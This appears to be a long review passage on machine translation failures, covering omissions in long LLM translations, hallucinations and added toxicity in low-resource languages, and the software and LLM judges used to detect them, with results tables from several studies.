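Newer and larger models still seem to omit source content, at least from long texts. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) translated literary texts with nine LLMs, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They observed that LLMs often omit substantial content when the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. They also cite the WMT 2025 evaluation as evidence that strong commercial models omit content from very long documents. They do not report how often this happened or which of their nine models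 were affected.

To avoid the problem, they divided the texts into pieces of about 2,048 words. They flagged any translation less than 80% or more than 120% as long as its source, and found none. This rules out the loss of half a chapter, but if a complete translation would be as long as its source, a piece of 2,048 words could still lose about 400 words without being flagged.

Professional translators later assessed more than a million words of output from four of the models, including GPT-5.2. They could mark omissions, but the published scores combine these with mistranslations and additions as accuracy errors. The translators marked errors by highlighting words in the translation, which is awkward for a missing sentence because it leaves nothing to highlight.

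Automatic judges have a similar weakness. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that LLM judges generally flag fewer errors when they assess a whole document at once than when they assess its segments one by one. If an LLM checks a long translation in one go and reports few omissions, it may therefore have missed some.

### Why longer texts lose more

Some omissions have a simple technical cause. Every model has a limit on how much it can write in one reply, and a translation that reaches the limit stops there. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026), which describes software for translating long documents, lists other failures. The connection may break mid-sentence after a couple of complete paragraphs, or a content filter may end the reply early. A reply can also arrive normally but omit most of a multi-paragraph source. In all these cases the software receives some text, so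 checking only for empty replies would miss the problem. The paper does not estimate how often these failures happen.

Models also stop early or skip text when they have plenty of room left. A related task suggests that translation is only part of the reason. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), an LLM had to match Pali scriptures with existing English translations. It didn't have to translate, only to reproduce the whole English text, divided to match the Pali. When given whole documents in a single request, it recovered 71.5% of the material on average, and as little as 49% of one long discourse. Another request for the same discourse used all 65,536 output tokens allowed.

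The paper cites several possible explanations from earlier work. One is that a model can reliably produce texts only about as long as the examples used in its further training. If developers trained it mainly on replies of a few hundred words, it may end a translation at around that length, even if some of the source remains untranslated. Models also use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near the beginning or end. Research on document translation has found that quality declines as the input gets longer, and that translations of later sentences are worse than those of earlier ones.

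When an agent (an LLM that works through a task in steps) did the matching instead, it recovered 84.3% of the material, and a further check raised this to 92.1%. This fits the idea that long outputs cause the problem, but length may not be the only cause. Using smaller pieces in the paper's other tests also removed distracting notes and gave the model the right section of English to work with.

An LLM that generates text by sampling can still omit source content if it produces an end marker too early, and a long document gives it many more chances to do so. Beam search, which favoured short output in older systems, can't be the cause of these omissions because sampling doesn't use it.

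### Translating in pieces

The obvious remedy is to divide the document. If a program sends 200 sentences separately and receives 200 translations, the model has returned something for every sentence. *DelTA* (2024) translates sentence by sentence because its developers found that translating many sentences at once occasionally caused some to disappear. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) likewise found that, for the 10 longest documents in its test, translations made in a single request were clearly shorter than the human references, and that translating segment by segment reduced the gap.

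A model that translates each sentence separately lacks the context of the surrounding sentences. For example, to translate "It was broken" into German, it has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es" for "it", depending on the grammatical gender of the German noun for whatever was broken. If only an earlier sentence names the object, the model has no basis for choosing. It may also translate the same technical term differently in different sentences.

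Tan and colleagues' results show how large this drawback can be. They compared translations of text split into pieces of three sizes. An LLM judge marked each error as minor (1 point), major (3 points) or critical (5 points), and the score is 100 minus the error points per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | One sentence at a time | About 200 words | About 2,048 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
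| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 60.7 | 64.8 |

When GPT-5.2 translated pieces of about 2,048 words instead of single sentences, its error points fell from 16.6 to 10.0 per 1,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues attribute such gains to the wider context, which helps a model resolve ambiguities and keep its style consistent.

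An LLM judge that overlooks errors in long texts could produce the same pattern. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues gave the judge the whole document but had it assess one sentence at a time. They also calculated BLEU over each whole document, because an LLM judge sometimes fails to penalise omissions. With the longest pieces, GPT-5.2's BLEU score rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.9, and GPT-4o's fell from 38.2 to 37.2. Neither change suggests that the models were omitting large amounts of text at that length.

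The best size for the pieces depends on the model and its training. *DocHPLT* (2025) fine-tuned models on single sentences, on groups of 2, 5 or 10 sentences, or on whole documents. On the paper's own test set, quality rose steadily up to 10 sentences, but training on whole documents was always worse than training on groups of 10. In several cases, such as Qwen2.5-7B translating from English into Urdu, models trained on smaller groups or single sentences did better than those trained with more context. The scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how much of the decline was due to missing text.

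Training on longer texts can also help. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3.1 on translation between English and African languages. Scores for translations into the African languages generally fell as documents got longer, but models trained on longer texts handled long inputs better than models trained on single sentences.

Other methods translate in small pieces but keep some context. *DelTA* requests one sentence at a time and adds information from a memory of the document to each request. After each sentence, other LLM components update the memory with key information from the source and the translation. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation* has the model translate the segments in order in a single conversation, so its earlier translations remain in the context. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method gave better results on literary, educational and news texts than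 either a single request or translating the segments separately. The largest improvement, 4.16 BLEU, was on Czech school exercises, where the segments are often too short to make sense alone.

Both methods protect whole sentences or segments, but a model can still drop a phrase within one. Shao and colleagues' Llama 2 model translated one sentence at a time and still lost content from nearly a tenth of them. A program can check for missing sentences by counting them, but to find a missing "at present" or "two tablets", a person or another program has to compare each sentence with its translation.

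## What happens in languages with little training data?

A model can learn to write a language from any text in it. Learning how that language corresponds to others is harder without translations, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have few. A model translating from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, into English may get little usable information from the source but still write excellent English. It is then likely to produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, as a system did when Koehn and Knowles trained it on very few translations.

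Guerreiro and colleagues found that the M2M-100 translation models hallucinated in well over 10% of outputs in some low-resource directions. In low-resource languages, the source text contributed less to the models' predictions and detached hallucinations were more common. In other languages, most hallucinations were repetitive.

### Reading a language and writing it

Models can often translate from languages that they can't translate into. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Meta translation models for 1,600 languages and compares them with earlier ones on Bible text. When translating out of English, the earlier models did little better than chance on all but their best 300 to 400 languages. One of the new models, OMT-NLLB, can translate from almost any of the 1,600 languages but into only about 250. Translating from a language is easier because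 a model can draw on related languages, much as someone who knows Spanish can follow a good deal of Galician without being able to write it.

A language may have plenty of ordinary text but few translations, so a model can learn to write it fluently without learning to translate into or out of it reliably.

The Meta researchers found that translation quality changed markedly at about 1 million translated texts, mostly single sentences, and again at about 40,000, roughly what a Bible and one other source provide. Some languages were translated well with fewer than 1,000 texts, probably because they closely resemble a well-resourced language. A few were translated badly even with over a million, and one suspected reason is that the model's vocabulary covers their script poorly.

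### Token activation rate

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured how well a model's vocabulary covers a language. Words in a well-covered language tend to have tokens of their own, while software has to split words in other languages into small fragments, so the same few tokens recur. The token activation rate is the share of the vocabulary that appears in a sample of text:

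$$\text{TAR}(l, M) = \frac{\text{number of different tokens in the sample of language } l}{\text{number of tokens in the vocabulary of model } M}$$

For example, a sample of 3,000 Arabic texts contained 2,469 different tokens from the 151,669 in one Qwen3 model's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%.

The researchers tested 15 models, including general LLMs, encoder-decoder translators and Google Translate, on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples per pair. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly all the models for which the researchers could calculate them, and COMET scores dropped for pairs that included these languages. The sum of the source and target languages' rates correlated with COMET at between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode (0.32).

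Despite its name, the rate depends only on a model's vocabulary and the text used to calculate it, not on how the model translates. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore have the same rates, however differently their developers trained them. Qian and Scherrer use the rate as a stand-in for the amount of training data, which few developers disclose by language. In two models with published figures, languages with more data generally had higher rates. In one of them, though, Gujarati had a higher rate than Tamil (2.30% compared with 1.73%) despite making up less of the data (0.07% compared with 0.50%).

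Reasoning models tended to write longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). Whether this helped depended on the model. For the smaller Qwen3 model, language pairs with longer reasoning tended to gain more over the version without reasoning (0.79). For DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs with longer reasoning tended to do worse relative to chat mode (−0.98). This does not show that the reasoning made the translations worse, because difficult languages may cause both long reasoning and poor translations.

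The study measures overall quality and does not count hallucinations, so a low token activation rate is a warning of worse translation but not necessarily of invented content.

### Pandemic texts in 36 languages

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on a case where errors could be fatal. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They posted the study in January 2026 and later added results from May and June.

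The test had 2,100 sentences related to the COVID-19 pandemic, taken from sources such as Wikipedia, medical papers, public announcements and conversations with patients. The systems translated them between English and 36 languages. Nine were widely used languages such as Spanish and Swahili, and eight were other Asian languages with many speakers. Aid organisations had identified the remaining 19, including Dinka, Hausa and Zulu, as priorities.

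A system counted as usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters as well as words. A system that passed only one threshold was borderline. The table lists the BLEU score, then the chrF++ score, for translation into English.

| From | Google Translate | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.2 / 74.7 | 53.2 / 74.9 | 54.1 / 75.1 |
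| Swahili | 48.4 / 68.1 | 47.3 / 68.1 | 47.2 / 67.9 |
| Zulu | 49.8 / 68.4 | 47.8 / 67.1 | 47.6 / 67.7 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 26.4 / 47.3 | 17.0 / 35.9 | 21.3 / 42.4 |
| Kanuri | 24.5 / 46.3 | 12.3 / 31.3 | 12.3 / 32.2 |
| Dinka | 14.3 / 33.6 | 5.4 / 18.7 | 11.5 / 30.7 |

Of the 19 priority languages, 14 had at least one usable system for translation into English. Only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation out of English, and both results need caution. The software scored Khmer by characters, which tends to inflate the figures. Microsoft's BLEU score for Lingala was 28 points above any other system's, a gap the study does not explain. Microsoft's chrF++ score was also higher into Lingala (65.6) than out of it (52.2). This is the opposite of the usual pattern, although scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable.

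The thresholds come from rules of thumb. To check them, four people rated samples of translations into English from 1 to 5, with 3 as the minimum for use in a crisis. Their ratings suggested a similar chrF++ threshold (45.1) but a lower BLEU threshold (23.5), so some of the borderline systems may be usable.

A usable system can still make dangerous errors. Microsoft's translations from Lingala passed both thresholds, but the raters found critical errors in 7.1% of them. For Gemini's translations from Dinka, the four raters found critical errors in between 38% and 60%.

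### What the models invented

Bansal and colleagues also made a preliminary analysis of the errors, covering only translation into English from a few languages. Their examples come from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but they don't report how often each model hallucinated.

Hallucinations were prevalent in translations from Dinka and from Kanuri, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria. In many cases, the output for all 104 sentences of the conversational medical portion was invented. Many hallucinations had religious themes, and some were racist, sexist or violent.

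| Source language and model | Correct meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o | "since you have a fever" | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Kanuri, Gemini | Panama requires face masks outdoors | A passage about the Panama Papers and tax evasion |
| Dinka, Gemini | Antiseptic chemicals make soap kill germs | An instruction to kill people immediately |
| Dinka, Gemini | The World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls | The organisation has not yet approved masks against COVID-19 |

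The last example may be the most dangerous because it reads like ordinary health news. In the Panama example, the model apparently recognised one name and generated a familiar story around it.

Some models often produced no translation instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 62% of the Dinka sentences, often with a message that its knowledge of the language was too limited. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences to be translated into Kanuri. Neither response helps someone who needs a translation, but a refusal is safer than an invented medical instruction. Gemini attempted the Dinka sentences that Claude refused, so it had more opportunities to hallucinate.

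OpenAI's content filters also blocked many translations into English, including 27% to 28% of those from Lingala. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had produced hateful text or the filters had wrongly flagged harmless text. The filters blocked almost the same number of Luganda sentences for all three GPT models (381 to 386), which suggests that they were reacting to the source text.

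The researchers turned reasoning off for both GPT-5.4 models. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini was very slow in low-resource languages and used so many tokens that it returned blank output. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that reasoning gets longer in poorly covered languages. Because reasoning was off, the scores don't show what these models could do with enough time to reason.

### Does religious training text explain the prayers?

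The religious output resembles the prophecies Google Translate produced in 2018, and the suspected source is again the Bible. It exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make translations easy to match. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, notes that for many languages the only available translated text is religious. The Meta team used the Bible for both training and testing, but warned that a model that learned the Bible's old, formal style would sound unnatural and make errors.

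One of the Meta team's experiments suggests how repeated verses could harm translation. The team further trained a version of OMT-LLaMA, the family's LLM-based model, on 25 languages, using data that often repeated the same English texts many times, paired with different languages. Translation into English got worse, with the average chrF++ score for five of the languages falling from 48.4 to 42.7. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the repetitive English was responsible. Raunak and colleagues had seen hallucinations when many sources shared a few translations, but their pairs were mismatched, whereas Bible verses are real translations. The Meta team also did not report whether the worse output was religious.

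Some of the crisis translations used archaic-sounding words, such as "healers" for doctors. These could come from scripture or from translating a Lingala word too literally. The prayer mat in the Fulfulde example suggests Islam rather than the Bible, so that output probably had another source.

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) provides weak evidence against the idea. It reports that speech recognition models trained on New Testament readings showed little bias compared with models trained on other material. But a recording constrains a speech recogniser's output much more than a source text constrains a translation model that can barely interpret it. A direct test would train the same translation model with and without religious text and compare the hallucinations. None of these studies did that, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

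### Added toxicity

Added toxicity means insults or obscenities that appear in a translation but not in its source. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced Meta's NLLB-200 translator, provided lists of toxic words for detecting it in 200 languages.

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used these lists to check NLLB-200's translations of about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences described people in many ways, such as "I am a disabled parent", and the software found no toxic words in the English. The researchers excluded languages where it found toxic words in more than 5% of translations, because the word lists for those languages seemed faulty. Of the remaining languages, all but 13 were below 1%. Six were above 2%, and four of those (Luo, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka and Tok Pisin)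 were low-resource.

Both mistranslation and hallucination contributed to the toxic output. The model mistranslated "gangly" as a Catalan insult. When it translated "I love being chubby" into French, it added a vulgar word that corresponded to nothing in the source. To estimate how common each cause was, the researchers treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination. Among words that translated the descriptions of people, 54% of the toxic ones and 45% of the others fell below this limit. The difference is too small to identify the cause of any particular insult.

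Toxic text in translations has the clearest link to training data. Guerreiro and colleagues traced it to the web data used to train the M2M-100 models. It appeared almost only in low-resource languages, and larger models did not necessarily produce less of it. A model may have too few good examples in these languages to outweigh a bad one. *No Language Left Behind* therefore proposed filtering out training pairs with more toxic words on one side than the other. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) showed that software can also reduce toxicity during translation. Its method removed roughly 25% to 95% of added toxicity, depending on the type of text or speech, without lowering translation quality.

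Newer results on ordinary text are fairly reassuring. Alastruey and colleagues tested four models on harmless sentences in 207 languages, using a new toxicity detector. It flagged 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English and at most 0.07% of those out of English. The sentences were not chosen to provoke toxic output, and the detector was trained on more data in English than in most other languages, so it may miss more toxicity in those languages.

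### How fast is the gap closing?

Newer LLMs have narrowed the gap considerably in some languages. The table shows the crisis study's chrF++ scores for translation into English by GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4.

| From | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| Swahili | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Amharic | 51.4 | 60.7 |
| Ethiopian Tigrinya | 36.6 | 56.8 |
| Kanuri | 21.8 | 31.3 |

The gap between Spanish and Amharic fell from 22.7 points to 14.2. In Ethiopian Tigrinya, GPT-5.4 also overtook Google Translate, which scored 53.7. But a newer or larger model isn't always better. When the researchers asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani, which uses a different script, while GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji.

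Google and Microsoft added many languages between 2023 and 2026, but progress in the languages they already covered was uneven. Google's chrF++ score for translating from Lingala was 48.0 in 2023 and 47.9 in 2026. Its score for translating from Somali fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4. An aid agency that tested a service one year could get much worse translations from it later.

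The Meta models show faster progress across more languages. For translation into English, Alastruey and colleagues estimate that OMT-LLaMA conveys the core meaning of most sentences in 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, but that the number of languages with good translations stayed at about 130. These estimates come from automatic scores on Bible text. The new models had also trained on Bible text, though not on the same passages, so the gains may be smaller on other subjects.

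People also rated translations of other texts in 57 directions, on a scale from 1 to 5. OMT-LLaMA averaged 3.38, compared with 2.67 for the strongest earlier model in each direction. The improvement was largest for translations from well-resourced into low-resource languages, where the average rose from 1.61 to 2.99. In three directions, including Hausa into Kanuri written in Arabic script, OMT-LLaMA and the earlier model both still received the lowest score for most of their translations.

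## Can software or readers detect the failures?

Software can find many translations unrelated to their source, but it often misses a single invented word or an omitted phrase. Serious failures are so rare in ordinary text that most of a detector's alarms can be false. Readers who don't know the source language can notice garbled or repetitive output, but a fluent translation gives them little sign of what is missing or invented.

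### How detectors score a translation

A detector usually gives each translation a score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen limit. One of the simplest scores is the translation system's own confidence, meaning the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the translation and $T$ is the number of tokens in the translation. If a three-token output has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.34. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is −1.71. A system that gets little useful information from the source will often be unsure of each word, so a low average is a warning sign. Another way to measure uncertainty is to produce several translations with random parts of the network switched off and check how much they differ.

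Some detectors calculate how much the source contributed to each output token and flag translations where the average is low. They can also calculate how much each source token contributed to the output, which can reveal a phrase that the system ignored. Others look for unusual attention patterns, such as most of the attention going to the end-of-source marker. All these methods need the system's probabilities or internal values, which users of a commercial service may not be able to see.

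The remaining methods need only the two texts. A multilingual network such as LaBSE turns the source and the translation into embeddings, $u$ and $v$, and software compares the directions in which these lists of numbers point:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

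Quality estimation uses a network trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows logically from the other. Word alignment links words in the translation to words in the source, so an invented word should have no link. An LLM can also act as a judge when prompted to find the errors.

The table gives four of these scores for English–Spanish translations from Dale and colleagues. In every column, a lower score is more suspicious.

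| English source | Spanish output | Log-probability | Source contribution | Use of source tokens | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Correct | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." (correct) | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| "Oh" | The Spanish for "Why don't you do it?" | −2.18 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Two sentences about a tomb | Only the first sentence | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

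The correct translation of "Kemet" has the lowest log-probability, probably because it is short and consists of a rare word. The translation that omits a whole sentence has the highest, and only the use of source tokens clearly indicates that omission.

### German–English tests in 2022

Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2022 that a translation system's own confidence was a better guide to hallucinations than detectors built specifically to find them. They trained a German–English system on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, then used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They ran each detector on the output and sampled mainly from the roughly 0.4% of translations it rated worst. Professional translators assessed the 3,415 sampled translations. Even among these suspect translations, 60% were correct, 31% had less serious errors,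 and only 294 (9%) were hallucinations.

Among the detectors that don't need a human reference translation, average log-probability found the most hallucinations. It did about as well as COMET, which had a reference to compare against. The purpose-built rules did much worse:

- A rule that counts repeated four-word sequences found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations, though it raised no false alarms.
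- A search for identical translations of different sources found 10 hallucinations and also flagged 18 correct translations.
- Nearly all the translations with unusually high attention to the end-of-source marker were correct.

Quality estimation also did badly. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, was good at finding ordinary errors but missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about moving into rooms and opening the windows. A likely reason is that such estimators are trained mostly on ratings of reasonable translations, which include few completely unrelated ones.

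The translators saw only output that at least one detector had flagged. Hallucinations that every detector missed were left out, so the study shows which detectors found more hallucinations, but not what share of the total each one found. The study also covered only one system and one language pair. Later work on the same data, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), reported better results from source contribution and sentence similarity than from log-probability.

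### Eighteen translation directions in 2023

That improvement did not hold up when Dale and colleagues tested the detectors on more languages. Their dataset, HalOmi, contains 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 directions, all produced by a small version of NLLB-200. Five of the languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) have plenty of training data, and three (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba) have little.

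The researchers paired translations that differed in error severity and counted how often each detector ranked the worse one as more suspicious. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. The omission scores cover only translations without hallucinations.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Source contribution | 0.74 | 0.48 |
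| Use of source tokens | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Unusual attention | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Log-probability was again the most dependable of these methods for detecting hallucinations, ahead of the newer ones that had beaten it on German–English. The attention detector had also done well on German–English, but here it was close to chance. NLLB-200 puts about 75% of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker, which may hide more useful differences. However, ignoring the marker did not help much.

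BLASER-QE, a newer quality estimator not in the table, matched the best hallucination detectors in high-resource directions and beat them in low-resource ones. It is a multilingual network trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, which is closer to detecting hallucinations than predicting general quality is.

Methods that use a separate model to compare the source with its translation tended to fail in low-resource languages, where hallucinations are most common. A model trained on very little Manipuri can't tell whether a Manipuri sentence matches its translation. When Dale and colleagues scored detection of hallucinations and omissions together, the entailment model's score fell from 0.79 in high-resource directions to 0.52 in low-resource ones, and LaBSE's fell from 0.83 to 0.67. The translation system's own log-probability started lower but barely changed, from 0.69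 to 0.67.

### Finding what is missing

Methods that are good at finding hallucinations can be nearly useless for finding omissions. Average log-probability, for example, is calculated only from the words in the translation, so a system can skip a clause and still assign high probability to everything it writes.

Vamvas and Sennrich built a test for omissions that deletes phrases from the source. After each deletion, a translation model recalculates the probability of the existing translation, and a rise suggests that the translation lacks the deleted phrase. The model doesn't have to be the one that produced the translation. They used mBART50, a publicly available system for 50 languages.

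In the earlier example, "The doctor gave the patient two tablets for the pain" translates "Am Montag gab die Ärztin dem Patienten zwei Tabletten gegen die Schmerzen" but leaves out "On Monday". A full translation would probably start with "On", so suppose that "The" has a probability of only 0.2 given the full source, and that each of the other nine words has 0.8. If the software deletes "Am Montag" from the source, "The" becomes a likely first word, with a probability of 0.7. If it deletes "gegen die Schmerzen" instead, the probabilities of "for" and "pain" drop to 0.1 and 0.05, because the source no longer contains the words they translate.

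| Source | Average log-probability of the translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | −0.36 | Starting point |
| Without "Am Montag" | −0.24 | More probable, so "Am Montag" is probably missing |
| Without "gegen die Schmerzen" | −0.85 | Less probable, so the phrase is probably translated |

To find additions, the software deletes phrases from the translation instead and recalculates the probability of the source.

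Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on single-sentence segments in which professionals had marked errors. For Chinese–English, it found 62% of the segments with a marked omission, and 26% of the segments it flagged contained one. For English–German, the figures were 19% and 22%. It was much worse at finding additions. At most 4% of the segments it flagged for additions contained one.

Language experts who reviewed the highlighted phrases found that some of the apparent false alarms were real omissions that all three original annotators had overlooked. Even so, they judged that only 36% of the phrases highlighted as missing from English–German translations were really omitted, and 14% for Chinese–English. Differences in sentence structure between two languages can make a phrase look omitted when it was translated.

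Tests of LLM judges often exclude omissions. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) defined a hallucination as a text that does not follow from its source. By that definition, translating "it is cold and wet" as "it is cold" is not a hallucination. The panel of LLMs that judged the Pali translations did look for omissions, but its accuracy figures cover all types of error together.

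In the error-detection task at WMT26 (2026), entrants highlight errors in the translation and record omissions in a separate field. This field shows whether an omission is minor or major but not which source words are missing. The organisers planned to include GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash for comparison, so the task could provide evidence on how well recent LLMs detect omissions.

### Two detectors for LLM translations

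Vasileva and Sim built two detectors for the output of LLM translators. One is a quality estimator, trained on about 850,000 translations and then on artificial examples of added text. The other uses word alignment and raises an alarm when at least two consecutive output words have no counterpart in the source. The table compares them on three sets of translations. "Found" is the share of overgenerations that the detector flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of its alarms that were right.

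| Test set | Quality estimator: found | Quality estimator: correct alarms | Word alignment: found | Word alignment: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2024, mostly refusals and comments | 80% | 86% | 100% | 89% |
| Older German–English hallucinations | 25% | not measurable | 61% | not measurable |
| Small additions, English–Italian | 18% | 100% | 77% | 22% |

Refusals and comments are easy to detect because they contain long stretches of text with no basis in the source. The quality estimator missed three quarters of the older hallucinations, which came from the 2022 German–English data. COMET-QE had also done badly on the same data. That set contained only examples labelled as hallucinations, so neither detector could raise a false alarm. Vasileva and Sim dispute some of the labels, such as the one on "These are:", a shortened but otherwise reasonable translation of a German phrase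 introducing a list.

Small additions were hard for both detectors. The quality estimator found only 4 of 22. The alignment detector found 17, but it also flagged 59 of the other 175 translations. In one false alarm, the English word "get" had become "avranno a disposizione" ("will have available"), and the software did not link all three Italian words to "get". Only 3 of the 59 were clear cases of explicitation. Most of the other false alarms came from faulty alignment or freer wording, though the line between freer wording and invention was sometimes unclear.

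The alignment detector missed additions such as the Italian for "breathtaking" because it does not flag single unlinked words. Vasileva and Sim tried flagging these too, but this caused too many false alarms. Combining the two detectors gave the same result on small additions as alignment alone.

### LLMs as judges

LLM judges can recognise more kinds of error, but their reliability depends on the model and the prompt. Gogoulou and colleagues gave several open models a source sentence and two translations, and asked them to pick the one with an error. The test had 100 such pairs for each direction between English and French and between English and German. Most of the errors were deliberate changes to details such as names, numbers or dates.

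The results use F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct; a perfect score is 1. The best Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged between 0.74 and 0.87 with English prompts, depending on the translation direction. A much smaller entailment model scored between 0.73 and 0.88, so an LLM was not clearly necessary. With German instructions, the same Llama model scored 0.87 on German–English when the prompt defined hallucination and told it that it was an expert judge, but only 0.20 when the prompt used the word "hallucination" without defining it.

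Choosing the worse of two translations is easier than assessing a single one that is probably fine. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) tested LLM judges on the single translations in HalOmi. According to Vasileva and Sim, the LLMs outperformed BLASER-QE in high-resource languages and matched it in low-resource ones.

Marking the exact hallucinated words is harder still. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared a prompted GPT-5-mini with four trained detectors on 479 translations. GPT-5-mini had the best F1 for hallucinated words, but it reached only 0.435, and the others ranged from 0.216 to 0.411. The trained detectors had mostly learned from other tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, and the translations came from older encoder-decoder systems. The low scores may also partly reflect the labels, since it is often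 unclear where an unsupported phrase begins and ends. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors in general, found that such differences in labelling can substantially change the results, and that scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested LLMs of different sizes on detecting critical translation errors, such as reversed intentions and distorted facts. Larger models and further training both improved detection, and the LLMs outperformed smaller networks built to classify text. Chatterjee and colleagues tested LLMs and automatic translation metrics on their HAT dataset. HAT has thousands of samples for each language pair, compared with fewer than 200 per direction in HalOmi, so it can give much firmer results for individual languages.

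### Training on artificial errors

Real hallucinations are scarce, so developers often train detectors on correct translations that they have deliberately damaged. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) did this for Sinhala–English in *Fact over Fiction*. Their software replaced names, changed numbers, substituted opposites or swapped who did what to whom. It also used a translation model to produce random variations of English sentences. A network trained on the results reached an F1 of 0.841 for individual tokens.

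A detector trained this way might learn to recognise damaged English without comparing it with the source. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked for this by shuffling or removing the Sinhala sentences. The detector ranked a damaged translation as more suspicious than an undamaged one 97% of the time with the right source, but did no better than chance without it, so it was using the source.

The test errors were still the same artificial kinds as the training errors. The detector also received no examples labelled as omissions, and its training data included some harmless paraphrases, such as "stated" for "said", marked as errors. Success on artificial errors often does not carry over to real ones. Vamvas and Sennrich trained a detector on artificial omissions that did well on artificial test data but found only 6% to 9% of the segments with real omissions. Vasileva and Sim's quality estimator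 was trained on artificial additions but missed 18 of the 22 small ones.

Testing on artificial errors can also make the wrong detection method look better. Dale and colleagues provoked hallucinations by weakening the link between NLLB-200's encoder and decoder, which made the system rely less on the source. Source contribution, which measures that reliance, scored 0.83 on these hallucinations, while log-probability scored 0.72. On natural hallucinations, log-probability did better, with 0.79 against 0.74 for source contribution.

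### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a system hallucinates in 1 of every 3,000 sentences, roughly the rate that Wu and colleagues confirmed for four commercial LLMs. A detector catches 90% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of the other translations. In 30,000 sentences, there are 10 hallucinations. The detector catches 9 of them and also flags about 300 of the 29,990 other translations, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. The general formula is:

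$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{r\,c}{r\,c + (1-r)\,f}$$

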